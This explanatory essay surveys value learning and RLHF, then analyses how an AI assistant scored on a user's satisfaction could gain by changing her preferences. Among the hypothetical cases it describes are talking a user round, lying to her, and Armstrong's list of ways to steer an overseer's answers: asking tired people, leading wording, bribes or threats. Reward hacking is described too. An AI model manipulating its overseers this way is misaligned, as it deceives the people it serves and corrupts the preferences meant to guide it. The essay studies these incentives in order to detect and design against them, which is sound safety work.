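# How an AI system should treat the human intentions it infers, and how to stop it manipulating its overseers' preferences

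## How machines learn what people want

Value learning is the practice of building AI systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements, and then act on what they infer. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a berth on tonight's sleeper train to Vienna, but the railway's own site has none left. The assistant can try resellers and the waiting list, and perhaps find one. It can also mention the train's noise and keep promoting a cheap morning flight until she would rather fly, then book the flight. She gets what she wants whether the assistant finds a berth or books the flight, but in the second case it has changed her preference.

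Some talk of this kind is good advice (the train may really arrive too late for her meeting), and some is not. Whether a machine that exists to serve her should count both routes as success is an open question in AI safety, and answering it requires some knowledge of how such a machine learns what people want. Computer scientists mostly speak of preferences and philosophers of desires, but the two words are interchangeable here. An intention is narrower than a desire, because it is a desire that the person has decided to act on or have carried out. The traveller may want both a sleeper and a cheap trip, but she asked for the sleeper.

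### Why designers do not simply write the goal down

The older way to give a machine a goal is to state it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. This works for chess, where the rules define exactly what counts as winning, but much less well in a kitchen or on a road.

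*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its programmer must define a properly scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to do that. A rough approximation will often produce a robot that scores well on the formula without doing what people want.

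Driving raises the same problem. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that if you ask people in the street what they want from a self-driving car, they will say "collision avoidance", but they turn out to have other preferences too. A car that puts safety above everything goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Designers can add the missing preferences to the list, but it still ends up incomplete, and the weights are as hard to state as the preferences. Most people can't say how many minutes of delay one hard brake is worth. But they can drive, and they can tell a good ride from a bad one, so designers let the machine work out the goal from their driving and their judgments of rides.

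### Rewards and policies

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score. A *reward function* sets the score by assigning a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation. A *policy* gives the probability of each action the system might take in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains both with a thermostat set to a target of 70°F. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off more or less at random, and after many trials it learns a policy such as "on below 70, off otherwise".

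Since the same action can turn out well or badly, the system goes by *expected reward*: the average over the possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. An action with a 30 per cent chance of earning 10 points and a 70 per cent chance of earning nothing has an expected reward of 3. Over a run of steps, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the possible sequences of events under that policy. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest J.

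This arithmetic is the same whether or not the reward function captures what its author had in mind. In a common textbook example, a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up some dirt, and the policy that earns the most reward is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function on which that behaviour would score well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal, and began by describing the whole set of reward functions that fit a given policy. There is always more than one. For example, a function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because all behaviour scores equally on it. The observer therefore needs some other basis for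 choosing among the candidates.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the field by assuming that an expert is maximising a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures one feature of the situation s (for a driver, it might be speed or the gap to the car ahead), and each w is how much that feature matters. The designer chooses the features, and the machine infers the weights from the expert's driving. It does this instead of copying the driver's movements because a goal should carry over to roads the driver never took. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who held that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task.

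Real demonstrations can be interpreted in more than one way. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that watched a person set a table. When the person put a fork to the left of a plate, the robot couldn't tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. Newer algorithms allowed it to learn the pattern after a few demonstrations.

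Human error is a harder problem, since more demonstrations may only repeat it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who loses. At some point the player made a move that led to a forced loss, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well infer that the player preferred to lose. To avoid this mistake, the machine needs a model of how people fall short of their own aims, and its estimate of those aims will be about as accurate as that model.

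### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are difficult or impossible for people to demonstrate. For example, a person cannot easily show a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape how to move, but can often see which of two attempts is better. Christiano and colleagues built a training method on that ability. Their method assumes a "human overseer" who watches pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and for each pair picks the better clip, marks the two as equal or declines to compare them. They used these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores behaviour to predict which behaviour people will prefer. A reward model is a learned reward function, which means that the system infers from human data how to score outcomes numerically and then tries to achieve a high score.

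The link between scores and choices is a simple formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores that the model gives to the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right answer is obvious.

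Three processes then ran at the same time: the policy acted and learned to raise its predicted reward, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was updated on the new comparisons and used to score the policy. The overseers were contractors who worked from a one- or two-sentence description of each task, for between 30 minutes and 5 hours in all, and gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to train behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand. Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function. The gap between the learned score and what people wanted was therefore present from the start, in a simulated robot, and the policy tended to exploit it.

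The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and most people who know of it know it through ChatGPT. Lambert divides the basic recipe for a language model into three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. They then collect people's choices between answers to the same prompt and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, the language model answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

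Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π, π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has drifted from the one it started as, and β sets how much drift costs. They need the penalty because the reward signal is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a model that chases a proxy hard enough ends up doing worse at the thing the proxy stood for.

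In standard RLHF, an episode is a single prompt and a single answer. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so nothing the model writes in one episode can earn it reward in a later one. Developers can also treat a conversation of many turns as one longer episode, and they can repeat the whole procedure. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes refining the reward model in rounds, using new human feedback on the updated language model. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Another is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the score does not depend on anyone's preferences.

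### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the programme its best-known statement in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and he repeats it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
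3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell addressed these principles to the people who design machines, and did not mean them as lines of code. He uses "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. Preferences are a person's ranking of complete futures, and of gambles between them. In *If We Succeed*, behaviour includes choices, commands, requests and permissions, as well as inaction, artefacts and social structures.

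The second principle is unusual because AI researchers, who accepted in the 1980s that a machine may be unsure about the state of the world, mostly went on assuming that it knew its objective exactly. Russell thinks this was a mistake. He gives the example of a system that recommends medical treatments. Patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all have preferences that bear on the recommendation, and the system starts out knowing none of them. He and his colleagues express the principles mathematically as "assistance games", in which the machine must maximise a payoff that only the human knows. Christiano and colleagues saw their own method as a special case of this framework in which the human can only state preferences.

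### The overseer and the loop

All of these methods need an *overseer*, the person or group whose instructions, feedback or approval guide the system, and who may correct it. A contractor who compares clips and the traveller who wants a berth are both overseers.

The system acts, the overseer reacts, and the reaction can go back into the system as evidence, as a score, or as both. When the traveller writes "no early flights", her message is evidence, and the assistant revises its estimate of what she wants. When she gives the conversation five stars, the rating serves as a score, and training makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely. RLHF uses reactions both ways, since the overseers' choices are evidence for the reward model and the reward model's output is the score for the policy.

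In the simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only watches, and the person does what she would have done anyway. Russell observes that once the machine takes part, its presence affects what the person does. This often helps, because someone who knows that a machine is learning from her can slow down, exaggerate, or say outright what she wants.

The assistant can influence her preferences as well as her behaviour. Heating a room doesn't change the thermostat's setting, but the objectives of a machine that serves people are, as Russell puts it, "in us, and not in the machines", and people change in response to what happens around them. The overseer's mind is therefore both the source of the system's goal and part of the world the system can affect. When the assistant dwells on the noise of the sleeper train, it affects the same wishes that it consults to find out what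 to book. Russell lists among the open problems of his own programme the possibility that a machine might subtly influence a person's surroundings and gradually mould her preferences in directions that make them easier to satisfy. He adds that human societies already know this problem from propaganda.

Loops of this kind already run at enormous scale on social media, where algorithms choose what to show people and are scored by their designers on clicks or viewing time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell asserts that these algorithms learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. He cites a magazine article that he co-wrote, which is thin support for a claim about what the algorithms have done. The example still illustrates the loop well, because the viewer's tastes guide the system and the system can influence those tastes.

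*Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to let its overseers correct, redirect or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. A corrigible assistant stops when the traveller tells it to, and it does not manipulate her into not giving the order.

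## Treating a desire as a target or as a fact

The assistant that talks its traveller out of the sleeper train has done well under only one way of scoring its performance. A person's desire can play at least three roles in a machine's decisions, and these roles lead to different behaviour once the machine can change the desire.

A system that treats a desire as a *target* scores well if the person's desires end up satisfied, whatever those desires have become in the meantime. A system that treats it as a *fixed standard* scores well if the world matches the desire as the system found it, even if the person later changes their mind. A system that treats it as a *constraint* is scored on something else, and the desire only limits which actions the system may take. The difference between a fixed standard and a constraint matters because people who say that a machine should treat desires as facts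 to respect may mean either one.

### A hum through the wall

A woman who works at home asks her assistant to do something about a hum coming through the wall. Suppose her satisfaction with the room is worth 10 points. Getting someone to trace and silence the hum carries a penalty of 6 points, and talking her into not minding it carries a penalty of 1. If the assistant asked to try persuading her, she would say no. For the constraint, suppose also that the score for any permitted action is her satisfaction minus the penalty.

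| | Target | Fixed standard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the hum | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Talk her into not minding | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | not allowed |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With her satisfaction as the target, the assistant persuades her to accept the hum. Raising the value of her comfort above 10 points doesn't help, because that value appears in both rows and cancels out. At 1,000 points, silencing the hum scores 994 and persuading her scores 999, so the assistant still persuades her. Under the fixed standard, persuading her always scores worse than doing nothing, because the room is no quieter afterwards. If her comfort were worth 10 points and silencing the hum subtracted 12 points, the assistant with the fixed standard would leave the hum alone, while the one with the target would still persuade her.

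The constraint also leads to a silent room here, but it allows the assistant more options. If the hum comes from builders who finish on Friday, she would hardly refuse to hear about it, so the assistant may tell her. If the news settles the matter, the assistant scores 9.

Now suppose the woman learns that the hum comes from a machine that helps her neighbour breathe. She stops minding, and nobody has tricked her into it. With her satisfaction as the target, doing nothing now scores 10 and silencing the hum scores 4, so the assistant rightly leaves the machine alone. Under the fixed standard, silencing the hum still scores 4 and doing nothing still scores 0, so the assistant keeps trying to get the machine switched off on her behalf, though she would be horrified to know it. This is a case of *lock-in*, which means holding a person to earlier preferences that she has changed or would have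 changed.

The fixed standard also has a less obvious fault. If the assistant finds out about the breathing machine before she does, it has no reason to tell her, because telling her lowers the score and makes the room no quieter. A true explanation and a soothing lie both score −1. Under the target, both score 9, so the assistant would be as willing to invent a neighbour's machine as to tell her about the real one. The constraint handles the case best, provided that "what she would refuse" means what she would refuse if she knew about the machine. The assistant then has to predict her reaction to a fact she hasn't heard, and it may be wrong.

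### Shoppers and detectives

In her book *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if there is a mismatch, the detective corrects it by changing his list and the shopper by changing what is in the basket (Thompson 1998, *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on the book). Philosophers now call this difference *direction of fit*. On the usual account, beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to be changed to fit desires. Sobel and Copp (2001) set out this account in order to criticise it in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*.

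Anscombe adds that if the man's wife gave him the list, it has the role of an order. A machine that serves someone is in the shopper's position. If he can't find any butter and crosses it off, the list matches the basket, but his wife has no butter. A system whose target is satisfying a person's desires can likewise change the desires instead of the world, because its score measures only whether the two agree.

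A good assistant needs both directions of fit. It should update its picture of what the woman wants to match her, as the detective updates his list to match the basket, and then change the room to match what she wants. An assistant that uses the fixed standard changes the room correctly but stops tracking what she wants too early. It is like a detective who can still correct his notes about Monday's basket but ignores anything she buys on Tuesday.

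Sobel and Copp doubt that direction of fit can define belief and desire. Even if they are right, the point about machines holds, because it depends only on two facts: a mismatch between a wish and the world can be fixed by changing either one, and one change is often much easier than the other.

### The fox's grapes

People also resolve the mismatch by changing what they want, often without noticing. In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social theorist, borrowed the story for *Sour Grapes* (1983), and his term for the result, *adaptive preference*, is now standard. It means a desire that has adapted to what is available. In the title chapter, he uses the idea to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By their measure, the fox loses nothing if someone bars him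 from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get them.

In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton identifies the faulty assumption that satisfying desires is all that matters. If that were true, changing a desire to fit the world should be as good as changing the world to fit the desire. Holton reports two of Elster's objections. The fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he makes do without them. And if people's desires could adapt to anything, a rule to satisfy them would give no guidance, since every action would satisfy them.

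The second of these applies directly to a very persuasive assistant. Suppose persuading the woman always works and always lowers the assistant's score by 1. Then the assistant can score 9 whether the noise in the room is a hum, a pneumatic drill or a neighbour's trumpet. Her wishes no longer carry any information about what the room should be like, although they were the only reason to consult her.

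Changing a desire to fit the world is not always a mistake. Stoics and Buddhists do it deliberately, and Elster calls this *character planning*. The woman might ask for help minding the hum less, and an assistant whose fixed standard is a quiet room would score −1 for helping her. A designer could avoid this by including her wish to be less bothered among the desires the system finds at the start, but the system would then have to decide which of her two wishes takes priority.

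Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts in Elster of what separates the Stoic from the fox, and rejects all of them. First, Elster describes the fox's change as purely causal, but the Stoic's change has causes too. Second, he describes it as unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger, and nobody thinks that hunger undermines a person's autonomy. Third, he says that blind drives shape the fox's desires, while the Stoic's come from desires about which desires to have. Colburn objects that a desire of this higher kind can itself be suspect, as in the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife who was raised to want only obedient desires and suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes.

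Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences come from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw why he thought so. The woman who learns about the breathing machine, however, knows why she stopped minding and keeps her new attitude. Zimmerman (2003) argues in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* that we cannot separate responsible from non-responsible preferences by asking whether the person or somebody else brought about the change, because people can compromise their own freedom by resigning themselves to oppression.

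### Parfit's addictive drug

The fox loses a desire, but a system that earns points for satisfied desires could also add new ones. Derek Parfit gives the classic case against this in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines telling someone that he is about to make her life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. The desire becomes very painful if it isn't satisfied within an hour, but she will always have ample supplies. The rest of her day will go on as before.

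Parfit is arguing against what he calls Summative theories, which give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, depending on its strength, and add them up. He gives no figures, but suppose her wish not to be an addict has a weight of 500 and each morning's desire has a weight of 10. By the fifty-first morning the fulfilled desires outweigh the unfulfilled one, and the total keeps growing for as long as she lives, so Summative theories imply that the injection benefits her. Parfit finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

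Parfit rejects the obvious repair of ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have, because it implies that agony is not bad for the person in it. Someone in agony intensely desires to be out of that state but would prefer not to have that desire, so the repaired theory ignores it. An assistant that followed the same rule would discard the woman's complaint about the hum, because she would be happier if the hum didn't bother her and so would prefer not to have her wish for quiet.

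Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Someone injected with an addictive drug would rather not have become an addict, both before the injection and after it, and her morning cravings don't count. This gives the right answer, but it relies on her still regretting the addiction afterwards. A more thorough manipulator would change her global preference as well. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes such a case, in which a happy person could take a pill that makes her abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but raises her satisfaction over her lifetime. It argues that taking the pill could still be worse for her if she now prefers to honour the attachments she has.

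Her gladness afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. Parfit considers a choice between going to a party and staying at home with *King Lear*, where he would not regret either choice. If lack of regret showed that the choice was better, each evening would be better than the other. He concludes that one must also look at the preferences he would have had on the other path, and compare their strength. That is sensible advice for someone choosing how to spend an evening, but it is much less help against a system that can influence how glad the person will be on each path, since the system could make the gladness strongest on the path that is easiest for it.

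### From satisfaction to manipulation, step by step

These cases show what is wrong with using satisfaction as the only measure of how well someone's life goes. They don't show that a machine using that measure would manipulate anyone, which requires a separate argument with six premises.

1. The system takes the action with the highest expected score.
2. The score depends on whether the person's desires are satisfied at the end, whatever they have become.
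3. Some of the system's possible actions would change those desires, and it can predict roughly how.
4. Changing at least one desire is cheaper than satisfying it.
5. Nothing else in the score outweighs the saving.
6. The cheapest way to change the desire is one to which the person could rightly object.

If all six hold, the system manipulates her. Each of them is open to dispute.

A trained system need not maximise anything when it acts, since its policy may be more like a set of habits than a calculation. This objection weakens the argument but does not refute it, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely whether or not the system calculates. If persuading people scored higher during training, the system will do it more often later. But this supports only a claim about a tendency, and only for the kinds of persuasion that the system tried and that raised its score.

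The premise about the score is more doubtful, at least for Russell's programme, in which preferences rank complete futures. The woman's ranking today may well put "the room is quiet" above "the room hums and my assistant has talked me round", and a machine that serves today's ranking gains nothing by talking her round. So a designer can make human preferences the machine's only objective without making them a target. This seems the best of the objections, but today's ranking is hard to obtain. When the woman rates a conversation at its end, she judges it by the preferences she has then, so a system trained on such ratings has her later satisfaction as its target, whatever its designers intended.

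Some desires are also hard to change. If the hum gives the woman a headache, talk will not make her content with it, and an assistant that predicts people badly may only annoy her. How far this protects people depends on the desire, the person and the machine. The premise requires only that some desires can be changed.

A language model doesn't pay a builder's bill, but it can still have a reason to prefer persuasion, because difficulty lowers its expected score just as cost would. If an attempt to silence the hum has a 40 per cent chance of success and an attempt at persuasion has a 90 per cent chance, their expected scores are 4 and 9, even with no penalty for effort. Persuasion has no such advantage for the many requests that are easy to carry out, such as naming the capital of Peru.

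People also want not to be manipulated. What Parfit calls the Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about her own life, so on this view deception is bad for someone who wants not to be deceived, even if she never finds out. If that desire counts for 6 points, talking the woman round scores 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which is less than the 4 for silencing the hum. A target that covered all her desires might therefore restrain the assistant. But this depends on the weights, since talking her round would score higher again if the desire counted for only 4 points. The assistant can also change this desire. If convincing her that she doesn't mind being talked round takes off only one more point, the assistant scores 10 − 1 − 1 = 8.

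Honesty may be the easiest method. Lies have to be maintained and may be discovered, whereas one true sentence about the breathing machine is enough. When the truth serves the assistant's target, the last premise fails and the woman gets good advice. When it doesn't, as with a hum that comes from a badly fitted boiler, nothing in the score favours honesty. The argument shows that the safety of systems with this target would depend on how easy each method is and how persuasive the system is, either of which can change while the target stays the same, but it gives no reason to expect that every such system will manipulate people.

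### Promoting a value and honouring it

Philip Pettit's distinction in moral philosophy between promoting a value and honouring it helps to sort the three roles. The usual source for these terms is Pettit (1991), in *Consequentialism*. Someone who thinks the study of history is the greatest good can promote it by doing whatever produces the most historical study, which might mean raising money for universities instead of studying history herself. Or she can honour it by being a historian. Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one that promotes value overall. In utilitarianism that value is happiness, but Pettit explains in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* that consequentialists may count other goods as well.

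Satisfaction as a target is something to promote, and so is the fixed standard, since an assistant scores well on it by getting the room quiet by any means. Only the constraint makes the assistant honour the woman's wishes in Pettit's sense, because it governs how the assistant treats her along the way. A fixed standard removes the reason to change her desire for quiet, but it does not forbid the assistant to deceive her about something else, such as what the work will cost, if that silences the hum sooner.

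A consequentialist can reply that respect is itself a good to be promoted. The essay *Deontology* notes that the state of affairs a consequentialist assesses may include the act itself, so a designer could subtract a large number from the value of any outcome in which the assistant manipulates someone. With one assistant and one user, this penalty works almost like a constraint. The penalty and the constraint differ when manipulating one person would prevent the manipulation of others. Suppose an assistant could deceive one user and thereby stop a sales program from deceiving ten. An assistant that promotes respect would deceive her, while one that honours respect would refuse, and the sales program would deceive the ten. Both results are uncomfortable, but a user who wants to know whether she can trust her own assistant has good reason to prefer the constraint.

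*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) applies this debate to machines. It likens systems trained to maximise reward to people who follow act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce as much happiness as possible. It argues that the old objections to utilitarianism return as engineering problems, above all as *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It proposes borrowing the constraints that philosophers devised, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie described as devices for countering "specific evils". This remedy is limited because a designer can only write a constraint against a specific evil if she has thought of it.

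### Dewey's value learner

So far the system has known what the woman wants. A real one has to learn it, and the best-known early design for a machine that acts while it learns its own goal comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* recounts his case against giving such a machine a simple reward. If the reward were human happiness, the machine could alter the human mind so that it was happy with anything. Dewey proposed that the machine should instead be uncertain which *utility function*, a rule that gives every course of events a number, is the right one. In slightly simplified notation, it picks the action a with the highest value of

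Σ P(w | e, a) · V(w), where V(w) = Σ P(u | w) · u(w)

The left-hand sum runs over every possible course of events w and weights the value of each, V(w), by the probability of w given the action and the evidence so far, e. To calculate V(w), the machine evaluates w under each candidate utility function u and weights each result by the probability that u is the right function if w happens.

The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains why the weights must come from the future. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work, and it can find out which for a small cost. Its present goal is split evenly between the two destinations, so finding out would be a waste by that standard. Finding out is worthwhile if the drone uses the goal it will have once it knows where the person is, because the information lets it deliver the sandwich to the right place.

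The same essay points out that a machine of this kind does not have a changing goal. V is a single fixed function of the whole course of events, so what the machine pursues depends on how the designer specifies P(u | w). In the hum example, suppose the assistant considers two candidates for u, one on which she needs quiet and one on which any room will do. If P(u | w) is based on the last thing she said, then successful persuasion gives "any room will do" a probability of 1, and persuading her scores 9. If P(u | w) is based on what she wanted on the day she first complained, "quiet" keeps its probability of 1 and persuading her scores −1. The same formula can therefore treat her desire as a target or as a fixed standard, and making the machine uncertain about the goal does not settle which.

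Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses a deliberately absurd example to show what can go wrong. An agent is evenly unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it judges by its present values, asking leads to either one cake, worth 0.5, or three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. With Dewey's forward-looking weights, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3, so asking is worth 2 on average and the agent asks.

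That fixes the drone's problem but leaves a worse one. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question because it knows the answer. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, and it would give up to 1.5 points to have someone tell it "cake".

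Armstrong lists some ways an agent could get the desired answer. It could choose whom to ask, ask people when they are tired, or word its questions in leading or ambiguous terms. It could also choose hypothetical cases known to draw out a particular reaction or, at the extreme, bribe or threaten people. Armstrong also objects that Dewey's formulation does not distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent. He then derives conditions under which the agent gains nothing by steering what it learns. These conditions belong to a wider family of formal tests for an incentive to manipulate.

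*Value learners & wireheading* offers a rougher test, which is to work out whether the machine would raise its expected score by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Even a system that only picks out handwritten nines can fail this test if people's corrections define its goal and its actions can influence those people. The essay suggests having the machine predict its future goals with a model that leaves out its own influence on them, but concedes that this is a sort of "weird doublethink", since the machine must plan as if its actions lacked effects that it has every reason to expect.

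### Leaving the interface alone

Dewey's formula applies one score to everything the machine can affect, including the person the score comes from. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested limiting that scope. While thinking about corrigibility, he asked what it would look like for a person and a machine to work as one system in pursuit of the person's values, much as two processors might share a calculation. His best guess is that the machine should not maximise expected utility over the interface between itself and the person, though it may still do so over other parts of the world.

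The interface here includes more than a screen and a keyboard. Wentworth also mentions the person's *Markov blanket*, a term from statistics for the set of variables through which everything outside a thing affects it and is affected by it. For the woman with the hum, that would cover everything she sees, hears, reads, says and does. Her assistant could choose freely among builders, tools and times of day to get the room quiet, but it could not choose its words to her for their effect on its score, so it would no longer matter how easy it would be to persuade her.

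An exchange about the proposal showed that this is hard to state precisely. Another participant suggested a reward that is high when the person's commands determine the machine's actions and those actions determine what happens in the world. A machine with that reward would have an incentive to get instructions, but the participant conceded that a powerful planner might force a person to spend time with it and keep giving them. Because the reward depends on what crosses the interface, the machine has a reason to influence what crosses it. Wentworth raised a different worry, that the command could have the wrong effect. If someone enters "1" to switch a light on and the machine responds by turning a coin heads up, the command has determined the action and the action has changed the world, but the light is still off. The designer of the method behind this reward agreed that this version would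 have that problem, but replied that the participant who suggested it had left out a term meant to keep the link between command and result intuitive.

The assistant can't avoid the interface, because it has to ask the woman what she wants and report what it has done, and either may change her mind. If it discovers that the hum is keeping her neighbour alive, it should tell her, and the news will almost certainly change what she wants. Under Wentworth's proposal, the effect on the score can't be the assistant's reason for telling her. The assistant would need another rule for deciding what to tell her and how to say it, because the ban on optimising over the interface doesn't provide one.

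## When a learning system gains by changing its overseer's preferences

The table for the hum shows that persuasion raises the system's score. Designers of real systems have no such table, because nobody knows in advance what each action would score. But they usually know which things can affect which others, and that is enough for a rough test of whether a system gains by changing someone's preferences. This test takes the scoring rule as given. A system that is still learning its goal needs another test, to check whether its actions can influence what it learns.

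### A path through the preference

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first affects the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (the numbers the system tries to raise) and chance nodes for everything else. In its running example, a program recommends a daily calorie intake to improve someone's fitness. The intake is the decision and fitness is the utility. The best intake depends on how active the person is, but the program has only a step count, so activity and step count are separate chance nodes.

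If the woman's satisfaction is the assistant's target, the diagram for the hum has two routes from action to score:

action → noise in the room → score

action → her preference afterwards → score

Everitt and colleagues said that a system has an *intervention incentive* on a variable if it could score higher given the power to set that variable at will. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues, including Everitt, found this definition too broad. Under it, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even when it has no way of doing so. They replaced it with a *control incentive*, which counts only the influence that the system's own decision can have. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an *instrumental control incentive*.

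The definition relies on a thought experiment. Let the system act as it normally would, but give one variable, X, the value it would have had under some other action d. Call the resulting score U(X_d) and the ordinary score U. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every policy that is optimal for it, there is a situation that can arise and an action d for which

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

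In other words, the score depends on what the system's action does to X, even with everything else about the action left alone.

When the target is the woman's satisfaction, the assistant's best action is to persuade her to stop minding the hum, which scores 9 points. Suppose the assistant still talks to her and takes the 1-point penalty, but her preference is what it would have been if the assistant had done nothing. She still minds the hum, the room still hums, and the score is −1. Because the two scores differ, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her preference. Under the fixed standard, the assistant silences the hum and scores 4 whatever happens to her preference afterwards, so it has no such incentive.

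The diagram alone is enough to rule out an incentive to control the woman's preference under the fixed standard. Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram is compatible with a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. No choice of numbers can produce the incentive without such a path, but a path guarantees only that some choice would, and the actual numbers may not. If persuasion carried a penalty of 7 points instead of 1, the assistant with the target would do best by silencing the hum, for 4 points. In a quiet room the woman is satisfied whether or not she minds hums, so her preference would no longer affect the score. The path would still be there, and the incentive would return if the penalty fell back to 1 point.

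*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a service that chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, the opinions affect what the user clicks on, and the service is scored on clicks, so the diagram has a path from the posts to the score through the user's opinions. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, because an arrow looks the same whether a post shifts opinions a great deal or hardly at all.

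Carey and colleagues also define a *response incentive*, which a system has on a variable if every optimal policy acts differently when that variable changes. A useful assistant needs one on the woman's preference, because it should have acted differently if she had wanted the room warmer instead of quieter. So a designer wants the assistant to have a response incentive but no control incentive on her preference. This is possible if the diagram has separate nodes for her preference before and after the assistant acts. The assistant can learn the earlier preference and respond to it, but can't change it. The later preference creates no control incentive as long as no arrow leads from it to the score.

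The proof covers a single decision, but even a short conversation contains many. It also assumes that the system is capable enough to find the best policy and that the diagram has the right arrows. For example, Everitt and colleagues examine a question-answering system whose answers can influence the world. A designer who thought it only predicted events would leave out the arrow from the answer to the world and find nothing wrong.

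The test also doesn't separate good influence from bad, because telling her the truth and lying to her both affect the score through the same node. A path through her preference shows that the system may have a reason to influence her, but not whether she could rightly object to how it does so.
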